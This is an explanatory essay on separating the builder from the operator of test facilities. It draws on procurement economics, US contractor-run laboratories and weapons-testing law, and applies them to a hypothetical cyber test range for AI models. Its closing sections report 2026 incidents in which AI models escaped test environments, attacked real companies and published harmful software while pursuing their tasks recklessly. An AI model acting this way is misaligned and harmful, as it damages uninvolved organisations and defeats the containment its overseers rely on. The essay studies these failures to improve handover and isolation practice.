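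Both of Hart's investments cut costs, so a cost saving does not show which one produced it. A prison can use fewer guards if it has better sight lines, which may also make it safer, or if it has an electric fence, which might make it worse. *Public-Private Partnerships versus Traditional Procurement* (2013) supports this part of the theory with a laboratory experiment in which bundling gave participants stronger incentives to make cost-cutting investments, whether these raised or lowered quality.

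The evidence on roads is harder to interpret. In a European sample that Iossa and Martimort describe, partnership roads were expected to cost about 20% more to build than traditional ones. The builders may have spent more at the start to save on maintenance, or they may have charged more for bearing risk. The data cover only costs estimated before construction, so they don't show which method was cheaper in the end.

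Long-term contracts also tend to change after signing. Fabre and Straub cite a count of 535 renegotiations in 59 highway partnerships in Colombia, Peru and Chile between 1993 and 2010, or about nine per project. In the UK, the failure of two large contractors, Metronet and Carillion, left taxpayers with bills of hundreds of millions of pounds, and the government decided to stop using Private Finance Initiative contracts.

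Complex computer systems are an especially poor fit for having the builder also operate. In *Risk allocation and the costs and benefits of public–private partnerships*, Iossa and Martimort (2012) attribute this to the firm knowing things the sponsor doesn't. If a system performs badly, the firm may know that its design is at fault but blame bad luck during operation. The sponsor could refuse to compensate the firm for bad luck, but the firm would then charge a high price for bearing the risk. The sponsor might also relent once trouble arrived, and a firm that expects this has less reason to design the system well. The UK has recommended against public–private partnerships for complex IT projects.

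An AI test range is more like a complex IT system than a road. Its software is new, the models it tests change within months, and an operator that built the range can blame faults in the range on the model being tested.

Bundled contracts also take time and money to arrange. Iossa and Martimort report that British tenders for partnerships lasted 34 months on average and that procurement could cost 5–10% of a project's capital value. They also report that in 2006 the Treasury considered projects under £20 million poor value for this kind of contract. The invented test range costs $10 million, well below that threshold. A simpler contract without private finance would take less time to arrange, but its savings would still have to cover the cost of writing and enforcing it.

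### Adding a stake in the results

In all these models, the builder cares only about its income and costs, not about what happens in the prison or who uses the road. The builder of a test facility may also care about what the tests find. The firm in the invented case does, because it sells consulting to developer A.

The numerical example can include this with two amounts that are not in Hart's model. Let L be the sponsor's loss if a builder with a stake runs the tests and skews the results. Let D be the sponsor's loss if a separate operator runs the tests worse because it lacks the builder's knowledge of the design. Bundling then gains 6 − k − L and separation gains −D, so the sponsor should bundle only if k + L is less than 6 + D.

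Suppose k = 3 and D = 1. If the builder has no stake in the results, L = 0, so k + L is 3, which is less than 6 + D = 7, and the sponsor should bundle. If the builder's stake would lose the sponsor 5, k + L rises to 8 and the sponsor should separate. But if the range is also so intricate that a newcomer would lose 3 instead of 1, 6 + D rises to 9 and the sponsor should bundle despite the conflict of interest.

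A sponsor can rarely estimate L and D accurately. L is especially uncertain because the most harmful decisions may leave no trace. The comparison still shows where effort would help. A second copy of the logs reduces L by making distorted results easier to detect, and good documentation reduces D.

A stake in the results also makes the service harder to specify. The sponsor can count test runs, measure delays and check that the range is available when the operator promised. It can't easily check whether the operator gave each model a fair chance, because it doesn't already know the correct score. It could submit a model whose abilities it knows and check for the expected result, but an operator that recognises the model could take extra care with it.

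Construction is easier to check than operation, at least in part. The sponsor's engineers can count machines, confirm that each step of the planned attack works and look for shortcuts, though they may miss some, and realism is hard to define in a contract. Even so, under Hart's rule, the case for separating builder and operator is stronger for a test range than for a facility whose output is easy to measure. At a shared computing centre, for example, the sponsor can count working processors and completed jobs, so letting the builder operate it is less risky, as long as the builder doesn't compete with other users for machine time.

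Having someone other than the builder operate the facility removes only the part of L that comes from operating decisions. A builder that favoured A could fill the network with weaknesses that A's model was good at finding, and the results would then favour A even if an impartial operator ran every test correctly. The sponsor therefore still needs an independent check of the design.

Martimort and Pouyet show that a firm can gain from winning both the building and operating work even if separating them would serve the public better, so it has a reason to influence or even bribe the official who decides. A sponsor can guard against this by recording its reasons for bundling before it knows which firms will bid, and by asking someone with no part in the project to review them.

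### Partial roles for the builder

A sponsor can give the builder some of the incentive to design well without letting it run the tests, for example by tying part of its payment to later running costs. In the numerical example, a builder that receives all the savings invests i = e = 1, as it would if it operated the facility. If it receives half, it invests a quarter of a million dollars in each, and the net gain is 3.5 − k/2. At k = 6, the net gain is 0.5 when the builder receives half the savings, and zero under either full bundling or complete separation. Compared with full bundling, the builder reduces both investments equally, but the sponsor loses 2.25 from the smaller useful investment and gains 2.75 from the reduced corner-cutting.

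Hart mentions this method of paying the builder according to later running costs in a footnote, and warns that a court may be unable to verify those costs. Martimort and Pouyet find another drawback. The builder and the operator both bear the risk of unexpected running costs, so the sponsor has to compensate both. In their model, bundling remains better if good design saves only a little on running costs, and the payment method is better if those costs are highly predictable. At a test range, the running cost also depends on how many tests the sponsor orders, so the contract would have to use the cost per test or something similar.

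A builder and a separate operating company can also bid together. Greco (2012), in *Imperfect Bundling in Public-Private Partnerships*, shows that this weakens the benefit of bundling construction with operation, because the builder receives only part of any later savings. If each dollar spent on quality saves $1.50 in running costs, a single firm that did both tasks would invest some money in quality, but a builder that owned half of the joint company would get back only 75 cents per dollar and would invest nothing. Greco also finds that the partners tend to give the builder a smaller share than would be best for the public, so requiring a minimum share for the builder can help.

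A joint bid is a poor remedy for a conflict of interest, though. The builder keeps a share in the operator's profits and probably a vote on its decisions. If the sponsor requires the builder to hold a larger share to improve the design, the builder also gains more influence over the tests.

It is often better to let the builder maintain the facility while someone else runs the tests. Iossa and Martimort (2008) distinguish "hard" services, such as maintaining a building, from "soft" ones, such as cleaning, catering and security. The quality of the building greatly affects the cost of hard services but has little effect on the cost of soft ones, so the argument for bundling applies mainly to maintenance. By 2006 the British Treasury was advising against including soft services in bundled contracts. The division suits a test range even better, because a maintenance contract uses the builder's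 knowledge and makes it pay for poor construction, while someone else makes the decisions that the builder's conflicting incentives could distort.

In the invented case, the security firm would repair servers, update software and restore the network between runs for a fixed annual fee. A separate operator would set the token budget, choose the order of the tests and decide which runs to discard. The firm would need access to the machines, so it could still alter the range or read test data. The operator could limit this by granting access only for specific repairs and recording what the engineers did. The firm and the operator would also argue about whether bad maintenance or bad operation caused a failed run, so the contract should name an outside engineer to settle such disputes.

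### Letting the builder operate for a start-up period

A sponsor can also let the builder run the facility for a fixed period and then hand it to another operator. New facilities have faults, and the builder can usually find and repair them fastest. If the contract requires the builder to run the facility at its own expense until the faults are gone, the builder also has a reason to avoid them during construction.

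Operating the facility for a short start-up period gives the builder little incentive to make the long-term investments in Hart's model. A builder that bears running costs for one year of a facility's ten-year life receives only about a tenth of the savings. In the numerical example with k = 3, the net gain would be about 0.5, compared with 3 if the builder operated throughout. The main reasons for a start-up period are therefore to find faults and pass on knowledge.

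How much knowledge passes on depends on whether the next operator is present. Suppose the builder's stake costs the sponsor 1 million dollars in each year that the builder runs tests. A new operator's inexperience costs 1.5 million in its first year, 0.5 million in its second and nothing after that. Suppose also that its staff learn as much by working beside the builder for a year as by running the range themselves. With these invented figures, the losses over five years would be:

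| Arrangement | Loss over five years (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Builder operates throughout | 5 |
| New operator from the first day | 2 |
| Builder for one year, then an operator new to the range | 3 |
| Builder for one year with the new operator's staff beside it | 1.5, plus the cost of the second team |

A start-up period under the builder makes matters worse if the new operator arrives only after the builder leaves, because the sponsor gets a year of testing by a conflicted operator and then an inexperienced one anyway. Having both teams present is better than starting with the new operator only if the second team costs less than half a million dollars for the year. The start-up period would be more attractive if the builder had a smaller stake or the range were harder to learn.

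A sponsor may not learn everything it needs from a trial period. Before three large partnerships took over the financing and management of the London Underground, the parties could review and adjust the arrangements during a period of "shadow running". Iossa and Martimort (2012) report that government auditors still found it hard to tell whether the performance measures were easy or difficult to meet.

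The end date also has to be credible. By then, the builder has the passwords and the trained staff, so the sponsor may find it convenient to keep extending the contract six months at a time. A sponsor can make this less likely by choosing the next operator before the builder's operating period begins and paying part of the builder's fee only after the new team has completed a test without help.

The sponsor can reduce the conflict further by limiting what the builder does during the period. At the invented range, the firm could spend the first three months on practice runs with a publicly available model that none of the three developers made. These runs would expose broken servers and missing logs as well as real entries would, without giving the firm any scores for A, B or C that it could distort. The sponsor would wait three months longer for its first results, which may be too long if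 one of the developers is about to release its model.

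## Choosing the operator

A sponsor that separates building from operating needs someone else to run the facility, either from the first day or after a start-up period. It can use its own staff or another government body, hire a contractor to work in a government-owned facility, or turn to a non-profit, a commercial testing firm or a group of the facility's users. A sponsor can instead keep the builder as operator and have someone else inspect its work. Most of these choices remove some of the builder's conflicts of interest but bring new ones, and the candidates differ widely in how soon they can start and what they can pay their staff.

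### What each candidate brings

Keeping the builder as operator, under inspection, takes the least time and skill because its engineers already know the facility. The builder still has conflicting incentives, and inspection only makes it more likely that someone will notice if it acts on them. Inspection works well for decisions that leave a record, such as the order of the tests, but less well for judgements, such as whether the facility caused a failed run, unless the inspector can repeat the run. An inspector who can do that needs most of an operator's skills, so the arrangement may save less than the sponsor expects.

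A government body sells nothing to the developers it tests, so it has no fees or consulting work to protect. But its officials answer to politicians, who control its budget and may prefer some findings to others. It also has trouble hiring. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for nearly all US government workers, and pay senior researchers at least five times the cap.

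A non-profit can pay more than the government and has no shareholders who gain from a favourable result. But it still needs income, and its people can have stakes of their own. In 2006 the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, also sat on the boards of two defence subcontractors. IDA had worked on a business case for a multiyear purchase of F-22 fighter aircraft, and one of the subcontractors made a missile launcher for the plane. He resigned, and the Pentagon's inspector general later found that his board seats had broken IDA's policy, according to *Federal Research* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

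A commercial testing firm may have trained staff and be able to start soonest, but it usually hopes for more work from the companies it tests. The sponsor may also have few firms to choose from. When the US health department invited bids in 2001 to run its cancer research laboratory, it received only one offer. It later announced plans to renew the contract for up to ten years without a competition, and no rival came forward.

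Users know what they need from a facility, and when several of them run it together, none can easily take the best hours for itself. Groups of universities run several US research facilities. One such group, Associated Universities, has operated the National Radio Astronomy Observatory since 1956, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). But a consortium may favour its members over outsiders, and its members have to agree before it can act. It is a worse fit for a test range, because the most expert users there are the developers, who may share an interest in an easy test even if they compete.

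### Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories

Much of the experience with outside operators comes from US laboratories that are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The contractor employs the managers as well as the staff.

The model began with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), the government had neither the scientists nor the manufacturing engineers it needed. The Army's Corps of Engineers therefore managed the project and hired universities and industrial companies to do the work. The University of California, for example, ran the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, and let it keep hiring contractors to manage government-owned plants.

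In 1951 the commission set out four principles for these contracts. The commission was legally responsible for the atomic energy programme. It recognised the contractor as an established organisation with proven abilities. The contractor accepted that the commission needed full access to information about the work and as much control as it found necessary. Both agreed that the contractor should use its own initiative as far as the law allowed. The commission compared the relationship to that between a company and its branch offices.

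The department now calls this a management and operating contract. Federal purchasing rules define it as a contract to operate, maintain or support a research, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the establishment, which must mainly serve an agency's major programmes. The head of the agency must approve the arrangement in writing and can't delegate the decision. Other agencies with the necessary legal powers could use such contracts, but so far only the Department of Energy has.

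Under these contracts, the government decides what the laboratory should achieve and the contractor decides how. The government also controls security, safety and spending. NASA has a similar arrangement for its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology operates. After NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, it assigned the laboratory to build the rover and run the mission.

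The two sides often disagree about how much the government should control. In 2013, three think tanks complained that hundreds of government employees at the laboratories' site offices were checking decisions that research teams should have made, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the government has had reasons to look closely. In 2004, Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student.

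The division between "what" and "how" needs adjusting for a test facility. Scientists at a research laboratory need freedom over their methods to make discoveries, but at a cyber test range the methods include the token budget, the number of attempts and the rules for discarding failed runs, all of which can change a developer's score. The sponsor should therefore set these itself, with expert advice, and leave matters such as staffing and maintenance schedules to the operator.

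### Separating the operator from its parent company

A laboratory's operator may belong to a larger company that could profit from the laboratory's work. In 2008, for example, a subsidiary of the arms maker Lockheed Martin ran Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons.

*970.0905 Organizational and consultant conflicts of interest*, part of the Department of Energy's purchasing rules, requires every management and operating contract to include a clause on organisational conflicts of interest. The government's contracting officer must make sure that the clause restrains dealings between the people running the facility and their parent company and its affiliates. The restraints must cover personnel access to the facility, the transfer of technical information out of it, and any other advantages the facility could provide. At a test range, for example, the parent's consultants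 could not walk in to watch a test, read about an unreleased model or use idle servers for their own training courses.

The rule requires "appropriate" restraints, so their strength depends on what the contracting officer writes into the contract. These restraints are better suited to protecting secrets and machine time than to preventing biased results. The parent still receives the operator's profits and can normally replace its managers, so it could influence results without anyone entering the facility or copying a file. A sponsor worried about bias should check the parent's clients as well as the operator's.

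The same rule requires the operator to guard against biased work and unfair advantages when it hires subcontractors. This would matter if a range's operator hired the original builder for repairs, or a firm that also worked for one of the developers.

### Rules for federally funded research centres

Many GOCO laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), research bodies that a US agency sponsors and an outside organisation runs. In 2021 there were 42, and their operators included universities, non-profits and companies. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires an FFRDC to meet a special long-term research need that the agency's own staff and existing contractors could not meet as effectively. The sponsoring agreement can last up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review.

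An FFRDC may see more information than an ordinary contractor, including sensitive government data and companies' trade secrets. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, have no organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not use its special access to compete with private companies, and it may bid against them for a federal contract only if the contract is to run an FFRDC. It may work for other agencies only if the private sector can't supply what they need.

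These rules make it safer for companies to share their secrets. Developers B and C have less to fear from showing an unreleased model to the operator of a range if they know the operator can't sell a competing product. However, the ban on competing applies only to the centre, so the operator's parent and the parent's other subsidiaries can still compete. The centre therefore also needs restraints like those in the Department of Energy's rule.

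One Homeland Security contract that GAO examined bars a contractor from doing work for which it wrote the specifications, either as the main contractor or as a direct subcontractor. A sponsor could use the same rule to stop a firm from writing a specification for a test range that only its own staff could meet.

A centre's status as an FFRDC doesn't determine who owns it. The Congressional Research Service describes these centres as government-owned, while GAO calls them privately owned. The Department of Energy's laboratories are government-owned, but a sponsor can't assume the same of every centre. If the operator owns the building and equipment, replacing the operator may mean setting up a new facility elsewhere.

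The text of the rules is also changing. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* requires its contracting officers to use a revised version instead of the codified one from February 2026, and the Department of Commerce (2025) set its own switch for January 15, 2026. A sponsor writing a new agreement should work from the revised text.

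### Faults in the research-centre model

GAO's 2008 report covered eight FFRDCs sponsored by four departments. GAO chose them for variety, so its findings may not apply to the other 30 centres at the time. All four departments barred organisational conflicts of interest, but only Defense and Energy had specific requirements on the personal interests of contractors' employees. After IDA's president resigned, the Pentagon began requiring annual financial statements from employees who could influence findings. The contractor at the health department's cancer laboratory required only about a fifth of its staff to report possible conflicts and left the rest to judge for themselves.

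GAO also found that several centres were doing more work for clients other than their sponsors. Such work grew from $114 million in 2001 to $270 million in 2005 at Sandia, and from $47 million to $164 million at a Pentagon centre for command and communications systems. The Congressional Research Service discusses this growth as part of "mission creep", in which a centre moves into new fields or takes on new clients. An agency may have good reasons to lend its laboratory to others, but every new client competes for the staff's time and may have a stake in the laboratory's findings.

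Sponsors have tried to limit how much work their laboratories and centres take on. The Department of Energy's science office reviews a laboratory's outside work in depth if it exceeds 20% of the operating budget. Congress limits the staff time that the Pentagon can buy from its centres each year, but not their work for other agencies. Such limits also need enforcement, and a later GAO report found that the Department of Energy did not consistently carry out its own checks on outside work.

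Another criticism is that agencies renew contracts without inviting competing bids. In 2008 the Pentagon was still awarding all its FFRDC contracts this way, which the law allows if the agency can justify it. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists two laboratories whose contracts date from the 1960s and have never been reopened to competition: SLAC, run by Stanford University, and Pacific Northwest, run by the research organisation Battelle.

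Competition has often left the existing operator in place. Of the 13 laboratory contracts that the Department of Energy had opened to competition by 2008, the existing operator won 2 on its own and 8 as part of a group. A different operator took over in only 3. The existing operators may have been the best candidates, or outsiders may have known too little about the laboratories to compete with them. Los Alamos got a new contractor in 2018 after health and safety problems, but one of the new contractor's three partners was the University of California, which had been part of the previous management team.

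It is also unclear how much competition improves performance. The department concluded in 2009 that most new contractors had not done better than the old ones, and that it might have achieved the same improvements without competition. A long relationship with one operator also helps a laboratory attract and keep scientists. But a sponsor that never considers other operators has little leverage over the current one if it performs badly.

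### The weapons-testing rule

American law is stricter about who may take part in testing a new weapon. The Pentagon must complete an operational test, a trial under realistic combat conditions, before it can produce a major weapon beyond a limited first run. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an official independent of the weapon programmes, approves the test plan and its funding. The director then reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

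Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which was section 2399 until 2022, limits the part that contractors can play:

- Employees of the company that makes the weapon may not take part in conducting the test.
- The director may not hire anyone as an adviser on the test who helped to develop, produce or test the weapon for the armed services or another contractor.
- A contractor that did such work may not help to set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the weapon.

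Each restriction has an exception. The maker's employees may take part to the extent that the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. If the company's technicians will repair a radar during a war, the results of a test without them would be misleading. The director can waive the ban on advisers by explaining in writing how they will remain impartial, and the Pentagon's inspector general must review every waiver. The ban on setting criteria does not apply to a contractor whose only work on the weapon was testing it for the federal government, and the director cannot waive it for anyone else.

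A test range for AI models could adopt much of this. A developer's engineers could keep their model running during a test if they would do the same for customers, but they could not set the token budget or decide which failed runs to discard. When a developer asks to involve its staff, the sponsor can apply the exception by asking whether they would do the same job when the model was in normal use.

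However, the weapons rule restricts the maker of the product under test, not the builder of the range. In the invented case, the security firm made none of the models, so it could conduct the tests under a similar rule. If its consulting had helped A develop the model, the firm could not advise on the test or set the test's criteria. If it had only protected A's office network, neither restriction would apply, but the firm would still have an incentive to please A as a client. The sponsor therefore also needs a rule about the operator's clients.

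### Cuts at the testing office

An impartial testing office also needs enough people to do its work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts at the director's office, including an end to its contractor support. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions there. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

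Counts of the staff before the order differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, while the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. Both give 30 as the number left after the order. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, but the recovery was uneven. The cyber group had 9 of its original 10 positions, while the land warfare group had 5 of 19.

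The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. They also said that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. Their accounts are evidence of a risk, but GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed.

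The cuts also affected IDA, an outside contractor, which received a notice ending all its work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the office relied on a data store that IDA managed. A contractor can thus lose its work as abruptly as government staff lose their jobs, and the sponsor may lose access to its own records at the same time. A sponsor should therefore keep a current copy of the operator's data.

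In 2026 the office also took its annual reports off its public website, including some that had been available for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites a defence official who said foreign adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. Two members of Congress objected that the public reports helped ensure the Pentagon fixed dangerous faults.

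None of this changed the ban on contractors in section 4171. The office remained free of commercial ties to weapon makers but lost much of its ability to check their products. A sponsor that chooses a government operator can reduce this danger by committing several years of funding and writing the duty to publish into law or a contract. These protections have limits, since critics of the Pentagon's decision say the law already required it to put the reports online.

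### A proposed national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed that the Department of Commerce sponsor an FFRDC for AI, called the National AI Laboratory. The laboratory would develop ways to measure AI models, test them for security risks, support technical standards and advise on export controls. A university or non-profit could operate it, and the proposal mentions non-profits that already specialise in measuring AI.

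The proposal describes a smaller and a larger version of the laboratory. The smaller one, a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity FFRDC that Commerce already sponsors. The proposal compares the larger one to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That budget is about five times the $25 million in research money that Commerce committed to FFRDCs in 2020.

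Most of the money would go to people and computing. Testing models that companies have already trained takes millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, while training an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. The laboratory could still train small models for its own experiments.

Setting up an FFRDC usually takes 12 to 18 months from the sponsoring agency's first announcement. The cybersecurity centre took 17 months, from April 2013 to September 2014. The agency has to publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that existing organisations can't do the work, and choose an operator. Developers might release several generations of models in that time.

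The main alternative is to expand CAISI, the government's testing body. CAISI can start sooner because it already has staff and agreements with developers. But it has to follow federal hiring and pay rules, while a contractor running an FFRDC could offer higher salaries. The federation also expects researchers to value the freedom to publish, though it is unclear how many would accept a large pay cut for it.

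A new laboratory would still need a capable CAISI. The FFRDC rules require the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge the centre's work, and the proposal gives CAISI that task. If Commerce paid for the laboratory by shrinking CAISI, it would lose the people who could evaluate the laboratory's work.

Either choice would leave a conflict inside the Department of Commerce, which both evaluates AI models and promotes exports of American AI. The proposal treats these tasks as complementary, since buyers abroad may trust products that have passed a good test. But a department that wants to sell a model abroad has a reason to dislike a report that the model is unsafe. An outside operator would reduce this problem only if it could publish its findings without the department's approval.

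Another difficulty, which the proposal notes, is that top researchers may own shares in private companies, which complicates hiring them into government. An FFRDC that recruited the same people would face the same problem, so it would need the kind of rules on employees' conflicts of interest that GAO found missing at two departments in 2008.

### Comparing the candidates

The table summarises the choices for a test facility. A GOCO contractor may be a non-profit or a company, so one of the two rows below the GOCO row also applies to it.

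| Operator | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves or creates | Skill, speed and pay | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder under inspection | None, but makes misuse easier to detect | All the builder's stakes | Knows the facility and starts at once; inspectors add cost | The builder has no stake in the results, or no one else is competent |
| Government body | Need for developers' business | Political pressure on findings and budget | Quick if it has staff; low pay makes hiring hard | Results guide public decisions and funding is secure |
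| GOCO contractor | Builder's control through ownership | Parent company's interests; dependence on the sponsor | Can pay more than government; slow to set up | The facility is large and will last for many years |
| Independent non-profit | Shareholders' gain from results | Funders' and employees' interests | Can pay more than government, within its budget | Users must trust it with their secrets |
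| Commercial testing firm | Builder's stake in its own design | Desire for repeat business | Often has trained staff ready | It has no clients among those it tests |
| Consortium of users | One user's control over access | Members' shared interests; neglect of outsiders | Expert, but slow to agree | Members want accurate results and fair access |

The sponsor of the hypothetical test range can rule out a consortium of developers A, B and C. Each would watch for favours to the other two, but all three might want their models to look less dangerous. In that case, none would have a reason to object to a low token budget that reduced every score.

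A new research centre would also be a poor fit. The range costs $4 million a year to run, while even the smaller version of the proposed AI laboratory would need a few tens of millions. An existing government institute might run the range well if it had engineers to spare, but the sponsor would have to share them with the institute's other work.

That leaves the security firm, subject to inspection, or a non-profit or commercial tester with no client among the three developers. In the earlier start-up example, hiring a new operator from the first day saved the sponsor $3 million over five years. On those figures, the tester would be the better choice if its annual fee exceeded the firm's by less than $600,000.

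Competition for staff could easily use up that margin. Suppose the range needs ten engineers, and a non-profit normally pays them $200,000 each. Doubling everyone's pay to match an AI company would add $2 million a year, far more than the sponsor would save. Doubling the pay of only two would add $400,000, which the sponsor could justify if those two judged the failed runs and the other eight jobs didn't need such rare skills.

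The sponsor could then borrow from the GOCO model by owning the servers, the software licence and the logs, so that it could replace the operator without rebuilding the range. The sponsor would set the token budget and the rules for discarding runs before testing began, and the operator would apply them. The security firm would keep only the maintenance work. If the operator had a parent company, the contract would also bar the parent's staff from the test records and require the operator to report if any of the three developers became a client.

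If every qualified candidate has worked for A, B or C, the sponsor could ask each one to give up that work for the length of the contract, and perhaps pay it for the lost income. If none agreed, the firm could run the range under inspection for a year while the sponsor trained its own team. During that year, the sponsor would choose a sample of the discarded runs for an outside engineer to repeat, and each developer would receive the full log of its own tests.

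## Handing the facility from builder to operator

The engineers who built a facility know which servers fail, which shortcuts they took and which settings they changed in the last week of construction, and they may have written little of it down. A new operator that doesn't learn these things before the first real test can run the facility unsafely or misread its results, even if it is impartial. In 2026 several AI models got out of test facilities and into other organisations' computers. In the best documented case, the tests involved two companies, and neither knew that the models could reach the internet.

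### What has to change hands

The specification describes how each part of the facility should behave. For a cyber test range, it includes a map of the network, the attack routes the builder planned, and every connection to the outside world. It should also state assumptions that seem too obvious to write down, such as whether a model under test can reach the internet. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, the evaluation firm whose environment Anthropic used, says it now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers.

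The builder should also list the faults it knows about, with the date it found each one and any workaround. It has a reason to leave faults off the list, because it may have to repair them without pay. The sponsor can weaken that motive by paying the ordinary maintenance fee to repair listed faults, and nothing to repair faults the builder recorded in its repair notes but left off the list.

To control the settings, the new operator needs the administrator passwords, the software keys and a record of every current value. It also needs the records of earlier runs. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes a useful check on such records. If an evaluator discovers three months late that it set up a test environment wrongly, it should be able to tell a customer whether that customer's runs used the faulty setup. It can do so if each test left a record of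 the software version, the configuration, the person who approved it and any later changes. A new operator can keep such records from its first day, but only the builder can supply the earlier ones.

Finally, the parties need to put in writing who verifies each safety condition, meaning anything that must be true for a test to be safe. One named party makes sure the condition is met, and a different one checks it. This step is easy to leave out because each party may assume the other is checking.

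### The order of the handover

The documents come first because the next step, the acceptance test, relies on them. The sponsor and the new operator check that the facility does what its specification says before the operator takes over. At a range, engineers would try to connect from every machine to systems outside it, restore the network after a run and confirm that the logs captured everything.

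They would also confirm that each exercise has a solution. Anthropic's August 2026 rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards require this, because a model that can't complete a task often looks for other ways to do it, some of them outside the test. The rules also require testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in its enclosure. The model does this without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second enclosure.

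Next, trial runs show whether the new operator gets the same results as the builder. Suppose a publicly available model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts when the builder runs the range. If it succeeds in 31 of 100 under the new operator, the difference could easily be chance. If it succeeds in only 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the two teams should find out what they are doing differently before anyone tests a developer's model.

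Trial runs are a poor way to find rare safety failures. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and runs were independent, a trial of 300 runs would have about a 3% chance of showing at least one incident, and the operator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. The acceptance test therefore has to check directly for an open internet connection, which an engineer can do in minutes by trying to connect.

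The builder should hand authority to the operator at a stated time. From then on, only the operator can start a test, change a setting or admit a user, and the builder's accounts stop working except for agreed repairs. Otherwise, both parties may change the same setting, or each may assume the other is handling an alarm. Someone senior should also approve the first real test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers tests of highly capable AI agents. It is voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want tests to start or resume only if senior leaders accept the risk.

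The last step before real testing is an incident drill, in which the new team practises responding to a model's escape. It comes after the transfer so that the people who would respond to a real escape can practise with the powers they would actually have. They stop the run, cut the connection, save the logs and find out whom to call, while someone times them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and using short-lived passwords that operators can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A team does this, perhaps without realising it, when it tells a model that it has no internet access but doesn't check whether that is true.

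### The tests that reached the internet

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic reported on July 30 that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found six runs, in three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April.

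All three incidents happened in or alongside an environment belonging to Irregular. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise and was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

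Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection in the roughly three months since April. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. By the time it published, it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had detected the intrusion.

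In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's later assessment, these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that the earliest known incident had gone undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training and found no other case as serious.

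Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning treated the internet as part of the simulation. It later concluded that it had given that reasoning too much weight, and that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the main lesson for a handover is still the missing check.

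### Who controlled the tests

Both companies' accounts agree on some of the division of work. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional company name that turned out to match a real website. Anthropic supplied the models without their usual cyber safeguards and refers to the instructions as its own. It also had the transcripts, through which it found the incidents.

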